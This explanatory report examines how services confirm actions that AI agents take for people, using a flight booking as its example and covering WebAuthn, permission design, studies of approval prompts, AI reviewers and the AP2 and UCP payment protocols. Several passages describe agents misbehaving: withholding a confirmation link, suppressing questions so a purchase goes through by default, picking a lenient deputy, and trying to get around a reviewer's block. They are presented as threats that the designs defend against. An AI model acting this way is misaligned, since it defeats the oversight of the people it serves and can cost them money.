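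| Claim | Typical evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone touched a device | A tap on a phone or security key | The traveller's child tapped it |
| The device verified its enrolled user | A PIN, password, fingerprint or face match | A partner who knows the PIN entered it |
| A living person was present | A check that the camera captured a real face at that moment | The face belonged to someone else |
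| That person agreed to this action | A deliberate yes to displayed details, tied to the action | The traveller misread the cabin class |

WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, covers the first two claims. Level 3, a W3C Recommendation since 25 August 2026, defines user presence as an interaction with the device, typically a touch, and treats user verification as a separate test. The website can't tell from a successful verification whether the person used a fingerprint or a PIN, so a company that relies on verification alone can't truthfully call the result a biometric approval.

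Establishing that a particular person was present takes both a face match and a liveness check, because a recording could pass the first alone and anyone present could pass the second. Neither check shows that the person wanted to approve anything, since a phone's front camera can recognise its owner during ordinary use. For this reason, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) authentication guidelines, SP 800-63B-4, require an explicit act such as tapping a button, which establishes only that the person intended to log in.

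The same guidelines weaken the case for CIBA's matching codes. Gervais reports that NIST no longer accepts prompts that ask people to compare codes and approve, because people may approve without comparing them.

The fourth claim requires tying the confirmation to the action itself. Schrock's draft does this by changing what the device signs. In an ordinary WebAuthn login, the device signs a challenge from the website, usually a random number. Under the draft, the challenge is the fingerprint of the record containing the booking's fingerprint and the expiry time. The resulting signature shows that the device verified its user and that the confirmation applies to this booking. That verification doesn't include a liveness check, and a PIN is enough, so the partner in the table could still confirm the ticket.

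Requiring a face scan every time wouldn't be a complete answer either, because NIST requires a non-biometric alternative for people who can't use the sensor or don't want to. Gervais argues that the alternative needs controls suited to the same action. Otherwise, someone who couldn't pass the face scan would choose the easier alternative.

### A bad action shown truthfully

Suppose the agent requests business class, and the traveller's phone correctly displays "Business class, $1,200". The traveller, who is boarding a train, looks only at the destination and presses yes. Every check passes because the fingerprint matches, the traveller's own key signed the confirmation, and the airline received it within the time limit. But the traveller has bought a ticket they can't afford. How carefully people read these screens is a separate question that a better signature wouldn't settle.

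A traveller may also be tricked into deliberately confirming a bad action. A fraudster could persuade them to send $1,200 to a fake travel company, and the screen would correctly show the amount and payee. Binding would not prevent this, because it only ensures that the payment matches the one the traveller approved. The signed record might also make it harder for the traveller to argue later that they had never agreed.

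## How delegating principals answer

Suppose the traveller wanted coach, and the airline's question reaches their phone unaltered: "Business class, flight XY214, Newark to Madrid, $1,200, non-refundable." If the screen offers only yes and no, they can reject the purchase but can't ask for coach instead. They also can't say that they don't understand the request or that only their employer may approve it. Tsipursky recommends visible ways to refuse, ask a question, or pass the decision to someone with different authority. The table adds other possible responses, including not answering.

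| Answer | In the flight booking | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | "Yes, business class at $1,200" | The airline sells that ticket once |
| Refuse | "No" | The airline releases the seat and records that a person refused |
| Change the request | "Coach, same flight" | The airline drops the business-class request and opens a new one |
| Ask the agent to explain | "Why business class?" | The seat stays on hold, and the agent gains no permission |
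| Pass the question on | "My travel manager decides this" | The manager gets the question and the traveller's original instruction |
| Grant a standing permission | "Book coach to Madrid under $500 without asking" | The rule covers later requests, and this ticket still needs its own yes or no |
| Say nothing | The phone stays in a bag | The airline applies a default that it announced in advance |

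A changed request needs a second confirmation when the agent fills in the details. If the airline's page shows a coach seat at $480 and the traveller picks it, that choice already confirms the specific booking. If the traveller instead types "coach instead" to the agent, the airline should ask again, because the agent has to interpret the instruction, which is how it went wrong the first time. An explanation from the agent doesn't change anything by itself, and the screen should label it as the agent's claim, as AAuth requires.

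An agent can't tell from a bare refusal whether the traveller objects to the cabin, the price or the whole trip. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes a sensible rule for a similar case in its coding agent, Claude Code. When an automated reviewer blocks an action, the agent is given the reason and told to find a safer path without trying to get around the block. Under that rule, the travel program could look for a coach seat, but it couldn't try to buy the same business-class seat through another website.

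Agents seem able to follow such answers in simple tests. *DelegationBench* (2026) measures when agents ask before acting. In one part, models received a standing policy and a task, and if they asked for approval, they got a yes, a no, or a yes with a change. They acted without a required approval in only 2 of 600 cases. Some Claude and GPT-OSS models asked again after getting a yes, which is safe but tries the person's patience. The policies in these tests were explicit, but the traveller's wish for coach was somewhere in a long conversation.

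### What a standing permission should contain

A traveller who often flies to Madrid may not want to confirm every ticket. They might tell the airline: "Until 30 November, my travel program may buy up to two coach tickets between Newark and Madrid, for no more than $500 each and $900 in total." The table lists the fields such a permission needs.

| Field | In this permission | What could happen if it were missing |
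|---|---|---|
| Agent | Only the travel program | Any agent on the account could use the permission |
| Action | Buying a ticket | The agent could cancel a good booking |
| Route | Newark to Madrid or back | The agent could buy a ticket to Málaga |
| Travel dates | 18 to 30 November | The agent could book the right flight in the wrong month |
| Cabin | Coach | A discounted business-class seat could qualify |
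| Flight number | May vary | The traveller would have to confirm every change of schedule |
| Price per ticket | At most $500 | One ticket could use the whole budget |
| Total | At most $900 | Two tickets could cost $1,000 |
| Number of uses | Two | A faulty agent could buy many cheap tickets |
| Expiry | 30 November | The permission could outlive the trip |

The permission leaves only the flight number entirely unrestricted. If a request involves something the permission doesn't mention, such as a paid seat upgrade, the airline should ask the person who gave the permission.

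The airline also has to prevent simultaneous requests from exceeding the limit together. If two requests for $480 arrive at the same moment and the airline checks each against the full $900 allowance, both pass and the traveller spends $960. To prevent this, the airline has to deduct the amount from the allowance as soon as it accepts a request, and restore it only if the sale fails. If the traveller also lets the agent choose the airline, someone who can see every purchase, such as the traveller's bank or a service like AAuth's person server, has to track the total.

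Zhang and Xu's definition of delegated authority requires that the account holder be able to end the agent's access. Withdrawing a permission should be easier than granting one, because the traveller can lose money if a thief widens the permission but only has to answer more questions if a thief withdraws it. A withdrawal should stop new purchases immediately and send any unfinished ones back to the traveller for confirmation.

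Some tasks are hard to reduce to fields. For decisions that fixed rules can't cover, Hardt designed a looser kind of advance consent in AAuth called a mission. The agent proposes a mission in ordinary language, lists the tools it wants to use, and the person approves it. The person server then keeps a log and checks whether each new request fits the mission's intent. This could handle unforeseen changes, such as a delayed connection or a new hotel. However, a mission to "arrange my Madrid trip" doesn't specify the cabin class, and someone has to interpret it each time.

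### Why a careless permission costs more than a careless yes

A traveller who carelessly approves the business-class ticket pays $720 more than the $480 coach fare. An agent that has wrongly concluded that the traveller likes business class could repeat the mistake on a monthly trip. If the airline asks about every ticket and the traveller has a 60% chance of noticing each time, they will buy an average of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, wrong tickets before catching the mistake, for an average loss of about $480. If the traveller had once pressed "always allow flights to Madrid", the airline wouldn't ask again, and a year of mistakes would cost $8,640 unless the traveller noticed the charges some other way.

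The calculation assumes that the traveller's attention stays constant and that one refusal corrects the agent. Under these assumptions, carelessly answering separate questions differs from carelessly granting a broad permission, even if the traveller is equally inattentive in both cases, because each new question gives another chance to catch a repeated mistake. A broad permission removes those chances and also covers actions that nobody has yet described to the person granting it.

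Developers often grant very broad permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule allowing shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. About 5% allowed every such command. Another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which are nearly as broad because an agent can write any code in Python. A developer who wanted to stop confirming one harmless script may have permitted every script. Anthropic's automated reviewer now ignores these rules while it is running. An airline could similarly refuse a permission with no price limit.

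Frequent questions encourage principals to grant these permissions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, which the paper attributes to users otherwise having to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompts showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often automatic approval works well.

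When people without a software background are asked to write rules before the work begins, they may instead put off the decision. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 US adults who don't work in the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the participant's assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

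Participants used one of three systems. One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, an AI reviewer handled eight harmless actions and sent the rest to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The third group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

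| System | Participants | Unrequested actions blocked | Questions per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| AI reviewer first | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action individually. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules.

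The comparison has some weaknesses. Participants who wrote "never" for a category weren't asked about it, which makes the remaining rule writers look more permissive. Yan also added participants to this group after random assignment had ended. And nearly everyone approved one supposedly excessive action, a call to the airport to confirm the flight, so they may have wanted it. Excluding that call, the approval rates were still 61% and 32%. The experiment can't show why rule writers approved more, but they may have felt that writing the rules had already dealt with the danger.

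A service could instead wait until the traveller has confirmed a few real bookings, then propose a narrow permission based on them. After three coach tickets to Madrid for about $480 each, it might propose booking two more trips on that route without confirmation, in coach and for under $500 each. The traveller would judge limits drawn from familiar cases rather than choose a general policy for "spending money".

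### When nobody answers

A traveller who doesn't reply may be asleep or still deciding, or may never have received the message. The airline can't tell which, but it has to act when the fare hold ends.

If the traveller doesn't answer, it can let the request expire or treat the silence as a refusal. The ticket goes unsold either way, but after an expiry the agent may reasonably ask again when the traveller wakes up, whereas a recorded refusal would make it abandon a flight the traveller might have wanted. MCP separates "cancel" from "decline" for the same reason.

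The airline could also go ahead unless the traveller objects in time. This is worth doing, on average, when

(1 − p)·v > p·L

where, as in the earlier cost rule, p is the chance of an error, v the value of a good request and L the loss from a wrong one. The formula assumes that waiting would definitely lose the booking. With a 2% chance of error, a booking worth $60 to the traveller and a $400 loss from a mistake, proceeding gains $58.80 and risks $8. But the airline asked about the business-class ticket because it looked unusual. If such a request has a 30% chance of being wrong and a mistake costs $720, proceeding gains $42 and risks $216, so the airline should let it expire.

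Proceeding by default also benefits anyone who can stop the question from reaching the traveller. A hostile agent could complete a purchase by not passing on the airline's link. The airline should therefore use this default only when it contacts the traveller directly, and it should record the sale as unanswered rather than confirmed.

| Situation | What to do after silence | Example |
|---|---|---|
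| Permanent, and waiting is cheap | Let the request expire | A non-refundable ticket six weeks before the trip |
| Easy to undo, and waiting is costly | Proceed and explain how to undo it | A refundable seat just before a fare rises |
| Permanent, and waiting is costly | Ask a deputy or use an earlier permission | The last seat home after a cancelled flight |
| Easy to undo, and waiting is cheap | Send a reminder, then let it expire | A choice of seat on a booked flight |

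The cancelled flight is the hardest case because both defaults can do serious harm. Before leaving, the traveller could permit the agent to spend up to $300 on getting home if the airline cancels, or name a deputy. The deputy needs the authority to make this decision, not just access to the traveller's messages, and the airline should record the answer under the deputy's name. If the agent chose the deputy, it could look for someone who would approve its request.

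Reminders help most when the traveller is likely to be available at a different time or on a different device. Three messages in ten minutes won't reach someone whose phone is off, and may pressure someone who sees them into approving. A reminder should point to the original question and keep its deadline, so that repeated messages don't turn one request into several.

By default, when Claude Code runs unattended, the agent must stop and consult its user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. If the program has no screen on which to ask, the run ends. That suits a coding job that someone can restart in the morning, but it would work poorly for an urgent task such as booking the last flight home.

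### What people do with approval prompts

Most evidence about how people answer agents comes from software that prompts developers to approve commands on their own computers. These prompts are more frequent than an airline's questions would be, and no outside company is waiting for the answer. The findings may therefore exaggerate how careless a traveller would be about a single $1,200 purchase.

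Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. An earlier Anthropic article gave the figure as 93%. In a 2026 Anthropic study reported by The Decoder, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose above 40% after roughly 750 sessions. The share of work steps that users interrupted also rose over the same period, from about 5% to 9%.

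Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something looks wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, similarly found that how closely they watch an agent depends on the apparent risk, their trust in the agent, and practical limits such as time and fatigue. Interrupting makes sense when work happens in visible steps that the user can reverse. It wouldn't help with an airline ticket, because the traveller would see the purchase only after it had gone through.

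Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, it replaced one confirmation prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command, which the system never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and they weren't risking their own code. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing these prompts with its automated reviewer, so an independent replication would be valuable.

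The earlier cost example assumed a 60% chance that the traveller would notice a mistake, and even 17% is far below that. If only 13.6% of travellers noticed, a question that cost $3.44 would prevent $1.09 of expected loss. At 5%, it would prevent $0.40, less than the $0.50 the example assigned to the traveller's attention alone.

People can also miss a change in a payment they started themselves. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) examines banks that confirm each transfer by text message. The message contains the destination account number and a one-time code that the customer copies into the bank's website. According to Finextra's *SMS banking passwords fail to stop hackers*, the researchers set up a simulated bank and altered the account number, as an attacker might, and participants failed to notice that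 the number in the message was wrong. The researchers simulated two types of attack, and about one in five transactions was vulnerable even to the obvious type.

The message contained the information needed to stop the attack, but the customer could complete the transfer after reading only the code. A yes button on a booking page has the same flaw. The airline could instead ask the traveller to choose the cabin from a list, then check that choice against the agent's request. If the traveller chose coach and the agent had requested another cabin, the airline would catch the mistake even if the traveller hadn't noticed it.

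Repetition makes warnings less effective even when each one is easy to read. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) combined brain scans and eye tracking with a field experiment in which people received permission warnings over three weeks. The share of warnings they heeded fell substantially, but much more slowly for participants whose warnings kept changing in appearance. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) puts the benefit of small visual changes at 20 percent. But a bank or airline that keeps changing its confirmation page makes a fake one harder to recognise.

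*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited budget that every request draws on. Its results come from modelling rather than from observing people, but the falling refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with them.

### Does a 97% approval rate mean nobody is reading?

A high approval rate alone can't show that people are careless. Each of these three users would approve 97% of requests:

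- A careful user receives 3% bad requests and refuses all of them.
- A hasty user receives 20% bad requests and notices only 15% of those.
- A user who reads nothing presses "no" at random 3% of the time.

Anthropic points out that its users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they can be critical when a question seems worth considering. But people may reject a plan because they want to improve it, whereas a routine command either runs or doesn't. The rejection rate for plans therefore doesn't show whether users read the commands. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

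Researchers can find out whether people approve requests carelessly by planting bad ones, because they then know the right answer. In Anthropic's experiment, people approved 86% of dangerous commands. Ordinary users approve 97% of all commands, so the danger made surprisingly little difference, although the groups and settings differed. The 86% figure is much better evidence of careless approval than the 97% figure.

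A test also has to include good requests, since someone who refuses everything would catch every bad one. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each judge six legitimate and six forbidden requests using one of four screens. Many of the forbidden requests looked harmless on their own. For example, a user had told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asked to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor was an approved recipient, but the agent had built the file from raw invoices.

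| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

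The drop from 55% to 24% shows that people in this experiment weren't simply pressing yes. With more information, they refused many more bad requests and only slightly more good ones, but they took twice as long. The last screen's advantage over the full log is less certain. After statistical adjustment, forbidden approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the last screen, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

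Hossain and colleagues' participants also caught far more bad requests than Anthropic's testers did. They made only 12 decisions, and half the requests were bad, while Anthropic's testers faced one bad command in a whole session of routine work. People probably look harder when problems are common. At a real airline, perhaps one booking in 50 is wrong, so it should expect results closer to Anthropic's unless its confirmation questions are rare or much clearer.

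Services could measure this with their own customers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends drills much like Schrock's, in which the service blocks the planted proposals before they take effect. It also recommends tracking how long people take to approve and how often they edit or reject a request. An airline would need about 100 planted errors to estimate the detection rate to within 10 percentage points. It would have to spread them across many travellers, because people who expect a test will read more carefully.

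### Letting a second AI system answer

If people miss most of the bad requests they see, the traveller might prefer to have another AI system read the airline's questions. That system could either predict what the traveller would say or judge whether the request fits what the traveller has already said.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in various imagined situations, then built a system that used some of the answers to predict the rest. The predictions were right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% when the system was confident. Accuracy was 66.9% with no earlier answers from the person, and answers to one to four earlier requests raised it by 10.8%. The choices were hypothetical and concerned data, not purchases. A system that predicts a person's answers correctly would also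 reproduce their mistakes, such as a traveller's habit of approving every request.

Anthropic's automated reviewer, called auto mode, judges each action against the user's instructions. It blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their answers would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the reviewer blocked in that experiment. In an earlier evaluation, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far.

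Most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from reading too much into earlier consent. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes. The reviewer recognised that overwriting the project's history was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Similarly, a second AI that reads "Go ahead and book it" in the traveller's conversation might conclude, like the first, that the traveller had agreed to business class.

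Anthropic reduces one source of shared error by hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer, so the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Kodathala and colleagues likewise gave their language-model approvers the user's request exactly as typed. For the airline's question, the second AI should read the traveller's words and the airline's signed description, and should preferably run on a different underlying model from the agent's. It still wouldn't know about a preference the traveller never expressed.

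Whether the airline should accept the AI's answer depends on why the airline asked. If it wanted a second check on an unusual booking, a good AI reviewer could be more useful than a tired traveller. But if the law, the employer or the airline's own rules require a human to decide, an AI's yes doesn't meet that requirement, even if the AI is more accurate. The traveller may have authorised the AI to answer, but its yes then relies on that earlier permission and is not a new confirmation.

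The airline can easily mistake an AI's approval for the traveller's. AAuth lets a person server send a decision to a human or an AI, so approval from that server doesn't by itself show that a person was involved. If the AI can also unlock the traveller's signing key, its approval may look identical to the traveller's. The signed answer should record who or what decided and under which permission, and the AI should have a separate key.

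The airline can be less strict about an AI's refusal than about its approval, since a mistaken refusal usually causes only a delay or a lost booking. The traveller's AI could reject obvious mistakes, such as a business-class ticket after an explicit request for coach, and pass the remaining requests to the traveller. The traveller would have fewer requests to read but would still have to give any approval that requires a human.

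## Purchases and payments: who may challenge and who bears the loss

When the traveller pays by card, the bank that issued the card and the provider of the digital wallet that stores it can ask for confirmation, as can the airline. Payments also have detailed rules about who loses the money when a purchase goes wrong. These rules influence who asks, because a company that would bear the loss has more reason to check.

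### Challenges in the first version of AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an open protocol for purchases by agents that Google announced in September 2025. It relies on mandates, the signed records of what a user has authorised. Version 0.1 had three kinds:

- A cart mandate lists the exact goods and the price. The merchant signs the cart to promise that it will supply them, and a user who is present signs to approve it.
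- An intent mandate covers a purchase that the agent will make while the user is away. It contains the agent's own summary of what the user wants, and an expiry time.
- A payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part, and whether the user was present.

The merchant, the wallet, the bank or any other party to the payment could challenge it using an existing method, such as a one-time code or 3-D Secure, the card system's own check. The agent received a web link and had to show it to the user, who answered the challenge on a trusted page such as the bank's. As in CHEQ, an agent that withheld the link could stall the purchase but not complete it.

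Version 0.1 was also designed to prevent repeated questions. The wallet was supposed to be notified of each completed challenge so that the merchant and the bank could find out about it too. If the traveller had just entered a one-time code for the bank, the airline could skip its own check. But this worked only if the airline accepted the bank's challenge, and a one-time code wouldn't show whether the cardholder wanted business class.

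### The concert tickets

A merchant could also ask for an absent user to return and make a choice. In AP2's example, a user tells an agent to buy two tickets for a July concert in Las Vegas as soon as they become available, for at most $1,000 and as close to the main stage as possible. The user signs an intent mandate and leaves. When the sale opens, the merchant has three kinds of matching seats and can't tell which the user would prefer, so it asks to show the user all three. The agent notifies the user, who picks one and signs a cart mandate for those exact seats.

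The merchant could instead have sold the cheapest matching seats without asking. AP2 left this choice to the merchant, which would weigh lost sales against returns and unhappy customers. For a concert that sells out in minutes, many users would rather get a decent seat than be asked to confirm during a meeting. But a merchant that wants a quick sale has an incentive to treat a vague instruction as clear enough. A user could address both problems by adding a fallback to the mandate, such as "if I don't answer within ten minutes, buy the cheapest".

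The concert example was more of a plan than a working design. Version 0.1 gave technical details only for purchases made with the user present, and its roadmap left purchases made in the user's absence to later versions.

### Open and closed mandates

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* replaces the three mandates with two. The checkout mandate, which covers what the agent buys, goes to the merchant. The payment mandate, which covers the money, goes to the wallet, the card network and the payment processor. Each mandate can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, applying to one exact purchase.

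For a traveller who wants a coach ticket and won't be available later, it would work like this:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate for one coach ticket on either of two flights, and an open payment mandate for at most $500.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in the wallet app, displays both mandates. The traveller approves them, and the trusted surface signs them. Each contains the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
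3. The agent later puts together a booking, and the airline signs the details.
4. The agent signs closed mandates that contain the fingerprint of that booking.
5. The wallet checks the payment mandates against the $500 limit and releases a payment token. The airline checks the checkout mandates against the list of flights.
6. The airline and the payment processor return signed receipts.

If the traveller is present, there is no need for open mandates. The traveller sees the final booking and approves the closed mandates directly.

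Under AP2, the trusted surface must not use a language model. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably stop hidden instructions from misleading an agent, so it treats every language model as a potential attacker. The trusted surface can still be part of the agent company's own app, as long as ordinary code runs it.

This protects the traveller from an agent that shows one thing and requests another. But the agent writes the mandate, so if it misinterprets the request as one for business class, it will draft a mandate for business class, and the traveller has to notice the mistake on the screen.

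The signature's meaning also depends on who signs. The traveller's device may sign with a credential from a bank or another issuer that the merchant trusts, or the agent's company may sign with its own key after its trusted surface obtains the traveller's consent. If the traveller later denies having agreed, the company's signature shows only that the company vouched for the consent.

### Refusals with a signature

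Under AP2, the airline must return a signed receipt whether it accepts or rejects a mandate. A rejection contains an error code, and the four general codes have different consequences for the traveller.

| Error code | Meaning | In the flight booking | Can the traveller still approve the sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invalid_credential` | The mandate fails verification | The signature doesn't match | Not with this mandate |
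| `invalid_mandate` | The mandate doesn't allow this purchase | The agent requests business class under a coach-only mandate | Not with this mandate |
| `unresolved_constraint` | The airline can't tell whether the purchase meets a condition | The mandate asks for "a quiet seat" | Yes, by approving the exact booking |
| `mandates_not_supported` | The airline doesn't accept mandates for this action | The airline sells upgrades only on its own website | Yes, through an ordinary checkout |

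The third code, `unresolved_constraint`, handles vague requests like the one for concert tickets. Version 0.2 defines conditions for the choice of merchant and for lists of acceptable products, but none for "as close to the stage as possible". Developers can add one, but a merchant that doesn't recognise it must treat it as failed. The merchant can then return the code and bring the user back to approve particular seats. Under version 0.1, the merchant could have decided that the request was clear enough.

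Receipts also help prevent double purchases. An agent must not present another open mandate until it has a receipt that rejects the previous one. If the airline's reply gets lost, the agent has to find out what happened before it buys elsewhere. According to AP2's documentation, wallets, card networks and processors may also reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. The protocol therefore relies heavily on the agent's own software here, which is odd because it treats the agent as a potential attacker.

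Some of the documentation is still inconsistent about how to write amounts. The limit on a single payment is a whole number of cents, so a $500 limit is 50000. But one example sets this limit to 100.50, and the example for a total budget appears to use dollars. A developer who copied 50000 into the budget field could authorise $50,000.

### Where challenges went in version 0.2

The main specification has no section on challenges. The overview in AP2's documentation still allows any party to challenge a payment through methods such as 3-D Secure, and a merchant to bring the user back to confirm. But the version 0.2 documentation doesn't include the rule about sharing completed challenges, so AP2 no longer addresses the risk that several companies will ask the traveller about the same purchase.

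A merchant also has no error code to use when it can verify a mandate but still wants a human to review the order, perhaps because it is unusually large. The system that handles the rest of the purchase has to provide a way to request that review.

### Escalation in the Universal Commerce Protocol

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) covers the whole purchase, from the basket to the order, and can use AP2 for the payment. Under UCP's *Checkout Capability*, the merchant reports the status of each checkout. One status, `requires_escalation`, means that the buyer has to take over on the merchant's own page. The merchant must supply a link to that page and give at least one of two reasons:

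- "Requires buyer input" means that the merchant needs information that its programming interface can't collect.
- "Requires buyer review" means that the order is complete, but the law or the merchant's policy requires the buyer to approve it.

In UCP's example, an order has an invalid phone number, no delivery time and a total above the merchant's $500 limit for extra verification. The agent should correct the phone number first. The buyer then chooses a delivery time and reviews the order on the merchant's page. An airline with the same limit would require the traveller to review the $1,200 ticket but not the $480 one.

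The merchant can ask for a human for its own reasons, and the traveller sees the merchant's description of the order instead of the agent's. This fills most of the gap in AP2. By default, though, the agent in a UCP purchase can fill the basket, but the buyer has to place the order through a display that doesn't depend on an LLM. Only the AP2 extension allows the agent to complete the purchase alone.

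UCP could also help with the missing cabin class. A merchant can attach a notice that the shopping platform must display next to an item and must not hide. UCP's examples include allergy warnings, but an airline could use the same feature for "Business class, non-refundable". A platform that can't display the notice properly has to send the buyer to the merchant's page.

AP2 lets an agent fall back to an ordinary checkout when a merchant can't accept its mandate. But once a platform and a merchant have agreed to use mandates, UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* forbids either of them to return to an unprotected checkout in that session, which stops an attacker from avoiding the mandate by claiming that it didn't work. An airline that can't verify a condition should therefore ask the traveller to sign a closed mandate for the exact booking, which satisfies both sets of rules. Letting the traveller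 press "buy" on its website instead could break the UCP rule.

### A merchant's page opens on Shopify

Shopify, which runs online shops for other companies, already documents this kind of escalation. Its *Checkout MCP* says developers can set their software to open the merchant's page in the buyer's browser when a merchant requires review. This is the company's description of its own tool and doesn't show how often merchants use it.

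In a post on Shopify's developer forum, *Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform*, a developer building a shopping agent reports supplying the items, the delivery details and the buyer's identity. The system accepted all of these but refused to complete the order, gave "requires buyer review" as the severity, and sent the buyer to the shop's website. It described the checkout as "ineligible for completion via API" without explaining why, so the developer couldn't tell whether the order looked risky or the shop refused every agent. This is only one report, but it suggests that a system that challenges a purchase should give its reason, so that developers can fix problems on their side and buyers know what to review.

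### The bank's own challenge

3-D Secure lets a card's issuing bank check an online purchase before the merchant takes the money. Citi's *3D Secure Authentication* describes two routes. In the "frictionless" route, the bank finishes the check without asking the cardholder anything. In the "challenge" route, the merchant sends the cardholder's browser to an authentication page, where the bank may ask for a code or a fingerprint. The merchant then submits the payment with a reference to the completed check.

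The bank decides whether to challenge the payer or exempt the payment. Card companies can automate this decision, and Marqeta, a card technology provider, offers a service that evaluates which option to use.

The merchant and the bank may disagree about whether to challenge the cardholder. An airline, for example, loses the sale if the traveller gives up during the challenge, so it may ask the bank to skip the challenge under one of the European exemptions. The bank can refuse with a "soft decline", which means the cardholder must authenticate before it will consider approving the payment. The merchant can then try again with 3-D Secure. In a hard decline, the bank rejects the payment itself, for example because the card is stolen.

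An agent has to distinguish a soft decline from a final refusal. Otherwise, it may buy a worse ticket elsewhere when the first sale only needed a fingerprint. After a soft decline, the traveller also has to confirm a purchase they wanted the agent to make alone. If the traveller is asleep, the airline has to hold the seat or lose the sale.

UCP's *Payment Authentication Extension* (2026) gives merchants a standard way to pass the bank's challenge to the shopping platform. The airline should accept the order, start the payment and report it as still in progress while the traveller answers the challenge. UCP requires the platform to wait for the merchant's result. As with MCP's URL mode, the closing of the challenge page doesn't count as approval.

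The extension doesn't bring back AP2's rule against asking twice. UCP leaves the outcome of the authentication with the merchant and its payment provider, and the extension doesn't report it to the platform. An expensive ticket could therefore lead to three separate questions:

| Who asks | Why | What the traveller sees | What a yes establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trusted surface | The agent needs a signed mandate | The booking or its limits | The traveller authorised the purchase or the conditions |
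| The airline | The order is above $500 | The airline's page, with the cabin | The traveller approved the order |
| The bank | The payment looks risky | The amount and the airline's name | The cardholder authorised the payment |

If the traveller is present, the first two questions could be combined, as long as the trusted surface shows everything the airline wants the traveller to review. The bank's question is harder to combine with them because the bank wants to know whether a thief is using the card, and it usually has no information about the cabin.

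### How a completed challenge moves the loss

When a cardholder tells the bank that a purchase was fraudulent, the bank can take the money back from the merchant through a chargeback. If the merchant used 3-D Secure and the bank authenticated the cardholder, card network rules generally prevent a chargeback for fraud, and the bank bears the loss. If the merchant asked to skip authentication and the bank agreed, the merchant's side generally bears the loss. The details vary by network and region.

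Similarly, under European law, a payer whose bank doesn't require strong authentication bears no loss from an unauthorised payment unless the payer acted fraudulently. A merchant or merchant's payment firm that fails to accept strong authentication must compensate the payer's bank.

These rules give each company a reason to prevent fraud, but they don't address an agent's mistakes. Suppose the traveller uses a fingerprint to approve $1,200 on the bank's page and later discovers that the ticket is for business class. The fraud risk moved to the bank, but this payment wasn't fraudulent, so the traveller has to rely on the airline's refund policy or on a complaint against the agent's company.

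EBA (2025), a joint report with the European Central Bank, put payment fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023. This was about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Strong authentication remained effective against the kinds of fraud it was designed to stop, but criminals increasingly manipulated people into making the payments themselves.

In those cases, the payer usually loses the money. According to FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024*, users bore about 85% of the €2.2 billion lost to fraudulent credit transfers, or nearly €1.9 billion, mainly because scams tricked them into starting the transfers. An agent that accidentally misleads its user puts the user in a similar position, because the bank sees a genuine customer approving a payment.

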